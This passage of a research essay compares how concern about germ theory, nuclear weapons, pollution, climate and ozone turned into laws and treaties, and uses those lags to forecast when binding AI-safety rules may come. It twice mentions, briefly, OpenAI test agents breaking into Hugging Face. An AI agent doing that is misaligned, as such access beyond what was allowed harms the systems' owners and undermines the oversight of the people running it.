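Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whose 2025 study Hatz summarizes, put more weight on the plan's terms. They conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to lock in American dominance. That is probably not the whole explanation. Even the fairer Acheson–Lilienthal version seems unlikely to have succeeded, given Stalin's commitment to a bomb and his refusal to let foreign inspectors into the country. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that historians know much less about the Soviet side, and that one case can't show what a different shock might have changed.

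Talks dragged on until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952, according to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, was much weaker than the authority Oppenheimer had wanted. By then the arms race was well under way. The world's stockpile grew from fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

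### Fallout and the test ban

On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It exploded with a force of 15 megatons, about 1,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb and two and a half times what its designers had predicted. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*. All 23 crew members became ill, and one died that September. More than 30 million people in Japan, about a third of the population, signed petitions against nuclear weapons over the next year and a half.

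After Castle Bravo, people had to think about a danger that didn't depend on nuclear war, because fallout from tests was already getting into milk and children's teeth. Americans took a few years to notice. In 1955, only 17% could tell Gallup what fallout was, but by 1957, 52% called it a real danger. Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president, had proposed ending hydrogen bomb tests in 1956 and lost badly.

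Scientists and campaigners organized at about the same time. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto warning that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. Einstein had signed it just before his death. The manifesto led to the first Pugwash conference, in 1957, where 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in Canada. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE, also began in 1957 and had about 25,000 members by the summer of 1958.

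The nuclear powers began an informal pause in nuclear testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and the United States soon followed. After the two countries came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962, President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev both became keener on an agreement. In July 1963, negotiators in Moscow finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks, and the US Senate later approved it by 80 votes to 19.

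The Cuban missile crisis looks like one of Kingdon's policy windows, because it gave leaders a reason to use work that others had already done. India's prime minister had called for a halt to nuclear testing in April 1954, and American and Soviet experts had met in 1958 to work out how to detect secret tests.

It is hard to say how much the protests mattered. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, but allowed them underground. Public fear of fallout could explain those terms, but so could leaders simply wanting a treaty they could check. Other countries can detect an atmospheric test from a distance, while underground tests are easier to confuse with earthquakes. The two sides had failed to agree on a full ban partly because the Americans wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviets offered three.

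Campaigners probably put a test ban on the agenda and kept it there, while the Cuban missile crisis determined its timing and the difficulty of detecting underground tests determined its scope. Historians of peace movements at the University of Notre Dame would give protest more credit, and its role in the 1980s supports their view.

The treaty did far more to reduce fallout than to slow the arms race. The United States carried out more tests after signing it than before, and the two superpowers' combined arsenals roughly doubled by the mid-1980s. Public attention still fell sharply. The historian Paul Boyer found that 64% of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16% did in 1964. This fits Downs's issue-attention cycle well, except that people lost interest after a partial success and without having faced the sacrifices needed to solve the problem.

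### Treaties after the public lost interest

In 1963, Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The next year, China became the fifth country to test one. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections. In return, the five that had tested them promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate toward disarmament. The treaty took effect in 1970. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. Some governments might have decided against them even without the treaty, because of the expense or because an ally protected them.

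The superpowers first limited their own main weapons in May 1972, when President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty let each country defend only two sites against missiles. The other agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. It did not limit warheads, and both sides went on putting several on each missile.

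### Experts, protesters and national interest

Adler (1992) argues in *The emergence of cooperation* that a group of American experts developed the idea of arms control, persuaded their own government to adopt it and spread it to the Soviet Union. He calls them an epistemic community, meaning a network of specialists who share beliefs about how something works and what to do about it. Many of them worked at Harvard, MIT and the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Adler describes several factions among them, which differed on a good deal but had enough in common to oppose the same rivals.

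The experts' most surprising idea was that defending cities against missiles could make war more likely. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and either could destroy 900 of the other's in a surprise attack. The victim could still fire its remaining 100, which should be enough to deter the attack. But an attacker with 100 reliable interceptors might hope to stop them all. Both countries would then want more missiles, and in a crisis both would be more tempted to strike first. The experts concluded that both would be safer if neither could defend itself against missiles.

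Soviet leaders found this argument absurd at first. When Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, made it to Premier Alexei Kosygin in June 1967, Kosygin replied angrily that defensive weapons were moral. Five years later his government signed the ABM Treaty. Soviet scientists had been hearing the American argument at Pugwash and other private meetings since around 1960, which fits Adler's account.

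Realists would explain the change differently, because they hold that states pursue power and security and that new ideas matter little unless they serve those ends. By 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up in long-range missiles, so a freeze would no longer leave it behind. Its defenses around Moscow were poor, and the US Senate had approved a more advanced system in 1969 by a single vote. The Soviet Union therefore had reason to give up a missile defense contest it was likely to lose, even without ideas from Harvard. Boudreaux and colleagues similarly argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading further.

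National interest better explains why the American and Soviet governments were ready to sign arms agreements in 1972, but expert persuasion seems to better explain why the ABM Treaty limited missile defenses. Soviet leaders could have asked for a limit on American missiles while keeping the right to defend their own cities, so somebody had to convince them that defenses were part of the problem.

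Mass protest explains these years least well. University of Notre Dame (2025) attributes progress on nuclear limits mostly to protest and organized advocacy, but its examples come from the 1940s, the test-ban years and the 1980s. In 1968 and 1972, most American peace activists were campaigning against the Vietnam War. Protests in several American cities against plans to put missile defenses nearby probably strengthened opposition in the Senate, but they were small compared with the protests of the 1980s.

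### The freeze campaign

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a young defense researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Waging Nonviolence's *Framing matters* (2012) links the antinuclear movement's revival to the Senate's failure to ratify SALT II, the 1979 successor to the missile freeze. President Reagan's military buildup and loose talk of limited nuclear war then drew many more people into it.

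The campaign became one of the largest in American history:

| Date | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 1982 | CBS/*New York Times* poll | 72% in favor |
| June 12, 1982 | Rally in New York | About one million people |
| August 1982 | First House vote | Lost by two votes, 204 to 202 |
| Autumn 1982 | Statewide referendums | Passed in nine of ten states |
| May 1983 | Second House vote | Passed 278 to 149 |
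| October 1983 | Senate vote | Set aside, 58 to 40 |

The rally estimate comes from Politics Outdoors' *Froze and reversed the nuclear arms race?* (2012). The House resolution was not binding, so it would not have stopped any missiles even if the Senate had passed it.

In the same poll, support fell from 72% to 30% if a freeze would leave the Soviet Union somewhat stronger. Most people liked the idea of both sides stopping, but far fewer would accept a risk to get it. Americans in 1945 had similarly wanted to ban the use of the bomb while keeping secret how to make it.

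The freeze campaign faded quickly. Media attention dropped after 1983, according to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear Freeze campaign*. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform and lost to Reagan in a landslide. The superpowers never agreed to a freeze.

### Did protesters bring about the 1987 treaty?

In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It required both countries to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, and they had destroyed nearly 2,700 by 1991. Historians disagree about whether the protests of the early 1980s helped bring about the treaty.

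Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the disarmament movement, thinks protesters deserve a lot of credit. In *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, he describes how a small proposal grew into a mass movement that most of the public backed. His best evidence concerns the "zero option", Reagan's offer in November 1981 to cancel new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. An account on History News Network quotes an official who said the offer was key to dealing with "popular, street-level criticism". Richard Burt of the State Department told the British activist Mary Kaldor that the idea came from protesters' banners.

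Reagan made the offer partly for public relations. His officials were trying to weaken the movement, and many expected the Soviets to refuse. But when Gorbachev accepted something close to the offer, it was hard for Reagan to withdraw it, and it became the core of a treaty.

Other writers broadly agree with Wittner. At a Wilson Center event, a former editor of the State Department's historical records and a retired arms negotiator accepted his general argument but disputed some important points. The Arms Control Association's review of *Freeze!*, Henry Maar's history of the campaign, also concludes that activists changed both Reagan's language and his policies. The reviewer had already argued this, so the review is not quite independent support.

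The opposing view is that military strength made the Soviets negotiate. ZNetwork quotes George Bush as saying that the Russians couldn't keep up with Reagan's buildup, and that listening to the "nuclear freezers" would have prolonged the Cold War. The order of events gives this view some support. NATO began deploying its missiles in late 1983 despite huge protests, and without those missiles Reagan would have had much less to trade. But Soviet negotiators walked out in response, and there was no deal until after Gorbachev took power in 1985 and decided that he wanted one.

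The dates also suggest that the American freeze campaign gets too much credit. Reagan announced the zero option seven months before the New York rally, at an hour chosen to reach European audiences. The protesters he was answering were mainly in West Germany, Britain and other countries due to receive the missiles. European protest probably shaped the offer, the missile deployment gave it bargaining value, and Gorbachev's change of policy turned it into a treaty. The American campaign may have encouraged Reagan to keep talking about disarmament. The Foreign Policy Association's *Reflections 30th anniversary June 12 peace rally* points out that this talk also weakened the movement.

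### How AI researchers use the comparison

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history. They cover the early years of a powerful technology, rivalry between states, international institutions and domestic safety rules. She finds that scholars use the comparison in three main ways, none of which requires AI to be very similar to nuclear weapons.

People concerned about AI safety borrow terms from the history of nuclear weapons. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which countries deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the attempt. They also draw warnings from that history. Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies got through the security at Los Alamos, so a leading AI laboratory shouldn't count on secrecy to gain time for safety work.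 Radical plans from the period, such as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, also make it easier to discuss bold plans today.

AI differs from nuclear weapons most clearly in how limits on it could be enforced. Inspectors can count missiles and track uranium, but AI is software, which people can copy and hide. Many scholars therefore prefer to control advanced chips, which are physical and come from few suppliers. Even this is harder than controlling uranium, because chips aren't radioactive and a finished model can leak. But Mauricio Baker argues that, with enough preparation, checking compliance with an AI treaty might be no harder than with a nuclear one.

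Scholars also point out that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear work, and that AI changes much faster. Above all, there is no agreement about the danger of AI comparable to the reaction to Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe add that a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can reliably strike back, while nobody knows of a point at which more powerful AI stops being useful. OpenAI's leaders called in 2023 for an international body like the IAEA, and many of the reviewed works discuss that model, usually to stress its limits.

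Hatz argues that such differences can make the comparison more useful, because they can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is a fair point about policy design, but it doesn't help much with timing, since an 18-year lag is informative only if the causes of delay are similar. Her selection may also favor the comparison slightly. She left out works that discuss it without engaging closely with nuclear history or making recommendations, so some of its critics won't be among the 43.

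### The nuclear lags

The obvious date to start counting from is 1945, when the public and most governments learned of the bomb. Einstein's letter warning of it came six years earlier, in 1939, but was secret. For fallout, it makes sense to count from the Castle Bravo test in 1954, because fallout was a new danger to most people and the one the test ban addressed.

| Milestone | Years from 1945 | Years from 1954 |
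|---|---|---|
| Expert acceptance | 0–1 | 2 (National Academy of Sciences report on radiation, 1956) |
| Majority concern (US) | 0–1 for the bomb, 12 for fallout | 3 |
| Salience (US) | 14 at the latest, lost by 1964 | 5 at the latest |
| First binding law | 1 (US Atomic Energy Act) | None before the test ban |
| International agreement | 18 (test ban), 23 (non-proliferation), 27 (ABM) | 9 (test ban) |

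The least certain figure is the date when a majority became concerned about the bomb. In a large American survey in 1946, nearly everyone had heard of it and most people expected other countries to have it soon, but far fewer said they worried about it much. A poll asking whether the bomb was dangerous would have found a majority immediately, but a poll about personal worry might not have found one until the late 1950s.

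The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 also needs careful interpretation, because it didn't limit how many bombs the government could build. It came remarkably fast, gave a civilian commission control of nuclear materials, and set severe penalties for revealing secrets. The treaty row also depends on what counts as arms control, because a 1959 treaty had already banned nuclear explosions in Antarctica, where nobody was planning any. Counting that treaty would shorten the lag from 18 years to 14, or from nine to five if the count starts with Castle Bravo.

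## What do these histories predict for AI, and how reliable is the prediction?

In the three histories, a new danger got its first binding limits about 16 years after the first widely read warning. The same interval, counted from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014, would put the first binding limits on AI in 2030. But with only three cases, and such different ones, a fair range is 2018 to 2080. The calculation is an illustration, and its central date is too uncertain to plan around.

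No published study seems to have made this calculation for AI. Several forecasts based on judgment, mostly about how American voters will rank AI in 2028, are useful for comparison.

### The lags side by side

| Milestone | Germ theory, from 1867 | Nuclear weapons, from 1945 | Pollution, from 1962 | Climate, from 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert acceptance | 15–18 years | 0–1 | 1 | 2–7 |
| Majority concern | 33–43 | 0–1 (bomb), 12 (fallout) | 6 | 1 |
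| Salience | No record | 14 at the latest | 8 | Not reached after 38 |
| First binding law | 29–33 | 1 (Atomic Energy Act) | 8 | 2 (Finland), 22 (US) |
| International agreement | 25–26 | 18 | 10 | 4 (convention), 9 (Kyoto) |

Majority concern took between a few days and four decades to develop, so an average for that row would mean very little. The time to international agreement varies least, if we leave out the 1992 climate convention, which set no binding caps. Expert acceptance looks quick for pollution and nuclear weapons mainly because scientists had done most of the persuading before the date we count from.

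The nuclear column lists the Atomic Energy Act as the first law, but that act put no limit on American bombs. The 1963 test ban was the first rule to restrict what the main nuclear powers did with their weapons, so 18 years is the better figure for forecasting when a danger will be limited, though using it means counting a treaty as a law.

### A worked forecast for the first law

The calculation uses 29 years for germ theory (New York's spitting ban of 1896), 8 for pollution (the Clean Air Act of 1970) and 18 for nuclear weapons. Climate is excluded for now because it involved many of the same campaigners as pollution, and the same American law.

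Lags can't be negative, and they tend to differ by ratios, with one idea taking two or four times as long as another. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the lags follow a bell curve, suits data like that.

1. Take logarithms: ln 29 ≈ 3.37, ln 8 ≈ 2.08 and ln 18 ≈ 2.89.
2. Average them to get m ≈ 2.78. Converting back gives e^2.78 ≈ 16 years, the geometric mean of the three lags.
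3. Find their standard deviation, s ≈ 0.65.
4. Work out a range for one new case with the formula exp(m ± t·s·√(1 + 1/n)), where n is the number of cases.

The square root accounts for two sources of error. The new case will differ from the average, and the average itself is uncertain because it is estimated from only three cases. The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution, which gives wider ranges for small samples. With three cases, t is 1.89 for an 80% interval and 4.30 for a 95% interval.

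The 80% interval is about 4 to 66 years. The 95% interval runs from about eight months to 400 years, which suggests that three cases are too few to support a 95% interval.

| Start date | Central forecast | 80% interval | Chance of a law by 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 (Joy's essay) | 2016 | 2004–2066 | 68% |
| 2014 (Bostrom's book) | 2030 | 2018–2080 | 30% |
| 2023 (extinction statement) | 2039 | 2027–2089 | 3% |

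The last column is there because the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". If that counts as the first binding law, AI took ten years from 2014, a little longer than pollution. The forecast is consistent with this date, but it would have been consistent with almost any date. The result is more useful for judging the start dates. A law one year after the first warning would have been very surprising, which is a reason to doubt 2023 as a starting point.

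The forecast also depends on small choices about which historical events to count. Counting the 1946 Atomic Energy Act instead of the test ban cuts the central lag to 6 years, and counting germ theory from Semmelweis's trial in 1847 raises it to 19. Adding climate change as a fourth case gives a lag of 17 years using the American car limits, or just under 10 using Finland's carbon tax.

A forecast for a law that hasn't passed also has to account for the time that has already gone by without it. For example, counting from 2014, the model gave a 37% chance that the United States would pass a federal law within 12 years requiring AI developers to guard against catastrophe. Since no such law has passed, those outcomes can be removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. This moves the median date from 2030 to 2038 and leaves only about a one in five chance of a law by the end of 2030.

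### What other forecasters expect

The closest published forecast comes from a survey of experts in May and June 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median expert put the chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds at 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034.

Issuing an order to block one product is easier than passing a law, so these odds should be higher than the historical ones for a federal statute. The experts could also consider things that an average of old cases leaves out. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, though the suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. Still, the middle half of the experts' forecast spans only six years, while the middle half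 of the historical forecast, counted from 2014, spans about 21. The experts may know more, but the record of similar forecasts suggests that they are also too confident.

The best evidence on that record comes from a survey conducted in late 2024 and early 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, scored the answers of 421 forecasters, most of whom had worked on or studied AI. One question asked what share of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. The share was about 0.4% at the time of the survey. The median forecaster expected it to reach 2%, but the actual figure was about 0.6%.

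These forecasters underestimated the revenue of the leading AI companies by almost half, so they weren't simply too excited about AI. Three-quarters of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from human-level AI, such as extinction, above 10%, and a few expected public concern to pass 5%, partly because of AI safety. People who take a danger seriously may find it hard to imagine everyone else ignoring it. They can avoid this mistake, though. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the project's staff did unusually well on this question because they expected a slower rise.

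Later forecasts are still bold. In autumn 2025, users of the prediction site Metaculus estimated that 19.3% of Americans would name AI or technology as the top problem in January 2028 (*What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology*, 2025). By July 2026 the estimate had fallen to 11.7%. One user pointed out that three years of AI news had barely changed the share of Americans who gave that answer.

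Gallup found 1% in September 2026. Under the logistic equation, reaching the Metaculus forecast of 11.7% in 16 months would require the share to double about every four months at first. In Nixon's private polls, pollution went from 1% in May 1969 to 25% in May 1971, which works out to a doubling every five months. So for the forecast to come true, concern about AI would have to spread faster than the most sudden rise in the three histories. That could happen, since the July estimate came before Coxon's resignation post, and Gallup's poll, dated September 1, was too early to show the post's full effect.

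In December 2025, play-money traders on Manifold also gave AI an 80% chance of being at least as big a political issue as abortion in 2028, though one person will decide the answer by judgment. A stricter market, on whether AI would rank at least as high as abortion in Gallup's poll, stood at 60% in May 2026. Few Americans name abortion in that poll, so AI could rank as high and still be a minor issue.

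Commentators disagree even more. McGuire, in *The Coming AI Backlash*, predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue of the 2028 presidential election. He expects the best models to be 250 times more capable by then, and voters to feel the effects on their jobs, privacy and safety. Anton Leicht doubts that AI will ever rank alongside the cost of living as a political issue, and argues in *Seductive Salience* that AI politics will be about politics, not AI. Even if McGuire is right, much of the backlash he describes would be about layoffs and surveillance, which is unease about AI rather than AI safety concern.

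### Three cases the histories leave out

Germ theory, environmentalism and nuclear arms control all won. Adding other cases shows how much the forecast depends on that choice.

Ozone is the case where concern led to action quickly. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. Four years later, in 1978, the United States banned most CFC spray cans. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically each spring. In September 1987, 13 years after the first warning, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They signed before scientists had confirmed the cause of the thinning. It helped that a few chemical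 companies made most of the CFCs and could sell the substitutes.

Adding ozone's four years to the calculation cuts the central lag from 16 years to 11, and the forecast from 2030 to 2025.

*The Population Bomb*, by the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich, spread just as fast and was wrong about its main prediction. Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. The book sold millions of copies and made him a regular guest on late-night television. Famines killed millions of people in that decade, far fewer than he predicted, because harvests grew faster than the population. By the time this was clear, governments had acted. Congress funded family planning across the country in 1970. Indian officials sterilized millions of people in the mid-1970s, many of them under heavy pressure, and China began its one-child policy around 1980. The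 Indian and Chinese governments had their own worries about population, independent of Ehrlich.

Including the 1970 law, with its two-year lag, would lower the central lag again, to 8 years. The law probably shouldn't count, because it funded voluntary services and restricted nothing. Ehrlich's book matters more as a warning that an alarming idea can win over the public and change the law without being accurate. This kind of forecast measures only how fast concern spreads and affects policy, so AI safety concern could reach every milestone on time and still be mistaken.

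In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described "grey goo", tiny machines that copy themselves and might consume every living thing if they escaped. Like AI safety concern today, the idea had the advantages of a vivid story, a technically trained advocate and, after Bill Joy's essay in 2000, a prominent convert from industry. Michael Crichton put swarming nanomachines in a best-selling novel in 2002. In 2004, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering judged self-replicating machines too remote to need regulation, and Drexler co-wrote a paper explaining that useful nanotechnology wouldn't require them. Interest faded, and forty years after Drexler's book, grey goo hasn't reached any of the five milestones.

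Grey goo has no lag to average. A forecaster who works only with averages will drop it from the calculation without noticing.

### How leaving out failures distorts the estimate

The lags in the three histories apply only to warnings that eventually lead to a law. To get the chance of a law by some date, we have to multiply the chance implied by those lags by the share of warnings that ever lead to a law, which nobody knows. The table shows why that share matters, based on the lags in the three original cases.

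| Share of warnings that ever lead to a law | Chance of a law within 20 years | Chance that one ever comes, if there is none after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 100% |
| 50% | 30% | 29% |
| 20% | 12% | 9% |

The right-hand column matters for any milestone that AI has yet to reach, because each year without it is evidence that the idea may be one of the failures. Someone who started with even odds of a law should lower them to 29% after 20 years without one.

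The sample also excludes slow ideas that will succeed later, which makes the average lag too short. Historians also identify start dates by looking back from a success. If germ theory had failed, few people would now remember Semmelweis, and historians wouldn't debate whether to count the lag from 1847 or 1867.

Leaving out failures makes success look too likely, but a forecaster looking for famous struggles will also overlook quick successes, because they make dull history. This omission makes success look too slow. For example, programmers fixed the Year 2000 computer bug within a few years of the public hearing about it, and many people now remember it as a false alarm.

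Casual surveys of history have the same problem. *What does it take to ban a thing?* looks at how people got rid of child labor, chemical weapons and ozone-depleting substances, and rejects the idea that they simply realized these things were bad. That seems right, but three bans can't show which of their causes were also present in failed campaigns.

A better approach is to start with the features of AI risk and look for past efforts that share them. AI Impacts, a research group, has done this for early action on predicted dangers. The features it lists include little concern among respected scientists, a complicated prediction, a remedy useful only for that one danger, no chance to learn by trial and error, and action at least 15 years ahead. Very few successful efforts had these features. That should lower estimates of the success rate, but the description fits AI less well than it used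 to. Hinton and Bengio, two of the most respected scientists, are concerned, and engineers now learn from real incidents such as OpenAI's test agents breaking into Hugging Face.

### What could make AI's case faster

News travels faster than it did in 1962. According to Fortune (2026), the claim that AI could cause human extinction spent years outside the "Overton window", the range of positions that are politically safe to hold. Coxon's post made it national news almost at once. Among the original cases and ozone, the lag to a first law also fell with each later start date, from 29 years for the case that began in 1867 to 18 years (1945), 8 years (1962) and 4 years (1974).

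Climate change doesn't fit the pattern, because the American limits on car emissions came 22 years after 1988, even with cable news and the internet. Slow news didn't delay arms control either, since most of the world heard about Hiroshima within days. Faster media probably help people hear a warning sooner, but there is little reason to think they make legislatures pass laws sooner.

Rapid progress in AI seems more important. Voters could not see the effects of carbon dioxide from one year to the next, but new AI models keep doing things that people thought were years away. This gives the warnings some of the observability that Rogers found helps new ideas spread. Rapid progress also gives governments less time to act. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, compares AI with nuclear technology and concludes that traditional treaties may be too slow because AI spreads much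 more easily.

Oil companies spent years promoting doubt about climate science. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that leaders of the companies building the most advanced AI, by contrast, are calling for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. If elite cues shape opinion as much as the climate studies suggest, these calls give AI safety concern a big advantage over climate concern in becoming mainstream.

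Expert support may help AI safety less than it seems to. Bohr, Szilard and Franck knew as much about the bomb as anyone, and officials overruled them. AI developers also have products to sell, so their warnings can look self-interested. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) quotes Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, who told Congress that people in policy circles often treat talk of human-level AI as a pipe dream or "a marketing ploy". The same paper notes that political leaders often defer to AI experts because they can't easily judge the technical questions themselves. That deference helps AI safety only while the experts broadly agree.

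A few writers think the change has already happened. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) says loss of control went from a fringe worry to a mainstream political priority in under three years. Its evidence includes the Bletchley Declaration and a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing extinction. Neither meets a milestone, because the declaration was not binding and 43% is not a majority. The paper also concedes that concern among researchers and the public doesn't automatically change policy.

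### What could make it slower

AI has not yet caused a disaster on the scale of Hiroshima, or even of the Donora smog. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050. If such an event happened at all, the experts thought there was a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 31% chance by 2035. The public's figure for 2050 was 35%, so most Americans apparently don't expect the kind of disaster that led lawmakers to act in the past.

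Even a disaster might not be enough to bring fast change on AI. *Notes from the other existential risk*, by someone who has spent a career in the climate movement, lists Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and the Pakistan floods of 2022 as crises that produced no change in proportion to the problem. It borrows the writer Roman Krznaric's argument that fast change needs a crisis, a disruptive movement and ideas that are ready to use. AI has had at least a small crisis, in the Hugging Face break-in, and there are plenty of policy proposals, but it lacks a large movement. The histories mostly support Krznaric's argument. Nixon signed the pollution laws after 20 million people had turned out for Earth Day, while a climate bill that had already lost momentum failed despite the BP oil spill of 2010.

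Building such a movement may be harder for AI. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* tested competing political messages about AI and automation in experiments across several countries. The messages shifted people's policy preferences in the expected direction but made them less willing to take political action. These messages were about AI's economic effects, so warnings about extinction might work differently.

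Rivalry between countries is the most obvious parallel with nuclear weapons. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump opposes slowing AI development because China might gain an advantage. The public is less worried about this than the government is. About eight in ten adults in the poll said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. But support for controlling AI could shrink once pollsters mention the drawbacks, as support for the nuclear freeze did when they mentioned a Soviet advantage.

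Companies also have money at stake. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes new political action committees that aim to elect legislators who will avoid regulating AI, following the cryptocurrency industry's successful example. By contrast, it notes that historians credit nearly 300 American interest groups with at least one measurable policy change since 1945. That count has the usual flaw of leaving out groups that achieved nothing.

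The climate essay also argues that it is harder to win support for restraint on AI, since "nobody ever claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer". This understates the benefits of fossil fuels, which heated people's homes and ran most of the economy. Voters could give up today's chatbots far more easily than they could have given up gasoline in 1990, though that may change if AI starts to deliver new medicines. The essay makes a strong point about the number of companies involved. Billions of people burn fossil fuels, but only a handful of firms build the most advanced AI, so in that respect AI looks more like ozone than climate.

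Most of the factors that could speed up the process for AI affect how quickly people hear and believe the warning, but most of the obstacles affect what governments do afterwards. The most likely result is a longer gap between public concern and strong laws than there was for pollution, where majorities were worried by 1968 and Congress acted two years later.

### Are historical analogues worth using at all?

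The case for using historical analogues rests mainly on how badly people forecast without them, as Kahneman and Tversky argued. The 421 forecasters in the 2025 survey knew the details of AI very well and expected more than three times the public concern that appeared. Anyone who had checked how rarely a new issue enters Gallup's list would have guessed lower. Forecasters who use an analogue must also say what they are counting and from when, so their forecasts can be proved wrong.

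One objection to this forecast is that it treats three hand-picked histories as a statistical sample. The formulas assume that the cases are drawn independently from one population, and these weren't. Nuclear fallout taught scientists and the public to worry about invisible pollutants, so environmentalism partly grew out of the nuclear case. Lister, Carson and Oppenheimer also faced different kinds of government, opponents and dangers. A skeptic could fairly say that the calculation above is a guess of "some time in the next few decades", made to look more precise by logarithms.

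A deeper objection is that if AI transforms the economy within a few years, as some expect, the speed at which Victorian surgeons changed their minds may be irrelevant. Makrehchi, who reviews disruptions from the printing press to the internet, answers that societies eventually absorbed all of them into new rules and institutions. But this is another list that includes only disruptions people survived and could write about.

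The skeptics are mostly right about dates. Choosing between reasonable start dates moves the forecast by 23 years, and adding a single case moves it by five. The central estimate of 2030 therefore deserves little weight beside direct evidence, such as a bill close to passing. The analogues are more useful for identifying patterns that recur in very different settings. For example, in both the pollution and nuclear cases, open-ended attention fell sharply within a few years of its peak, but the agencies and treaties survived.

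### Predictions that polls, laws and citations can check

Applying the past lags to AI gives a range of dates for each milestone. The ranges below use the three original cases and exclude the 1946 Atomic Energy Act.

| Milestone | Past lags | Counted from 2014 | What to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert acceptance | 0–18 years | 2014–2032 | Safety research takes a growing share of AI papers, and other researchers cite it |
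| Majority concern | 0–43 years | 2014–2057 | More than half say they worry about extinction or loss of control, with the same wording each time |
| Salience | 8–14 years | 2022–2028 | AI stays near the top of Gallup's open question for at least a year |
| First binding law | 8–33 years | 2022–2047 | A law makes developers guard against catastrophe |
| International agreement | 10–26 years | 2024–2040 | States accept binding obligations |

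Most of these windows are so wide that AI is almost certain to fall within them. Only the salience window is narrow enough for AI to plausibly miss. If AI isn't among the leading answers by the end of 2028, it will have taken longer than either pollution or nuclear war, and climate, which has never been a leading answer, will look like the better comparison.

Some narrower predictions would be easier to prove wrong:

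- A majority should say they are worried when asked years before many people name AI unprompted. In Gallup's open question, a rise as fast as pollution's would take AI and technology from 1% in September 2026 to about 9% in January 2028. If AI follows climate instead, the figure should still be very low.
- If AI does become a leading answer, the share naming it should fall by at least half within about five years, while the share who say they are worried when asked stays high.
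- Early laws should mostly make companies test, plan and report, with hard limits on what they may build coming later. The first federal air pollution law paid only for research and training, and the 1992 climate convention asked for reports.
- New laws should cluster in the year or two after an accident or a change of government, and should reuse bills that lawmakers had already drafted.
- Among researchers, citations should rise more after experiments that show AI systems misbehaving than after open letters. Doctors came round to germ theory when Koch identified the bacteria, and 15 years of argument over Lister's results had done less to persuade them.

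## Has public opinion moved as predicted since 2015?

Americans worry more about AI than they did ten years ago, but they hardly ever name it as the country's main problem. General concern jumped in 2023 and has been flat since. By early 2023, about nine years after Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, more than half of respondents to a telephone poll worried that AI threatens human existence. Yet in every month from January to July 2026, 1% or fewer of respondents named technology when Gallup asked an open question about the country's main problem. In these respects AI looks a lot like climate change, which most Americans worry about but very few put first.

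### General concern jumped once

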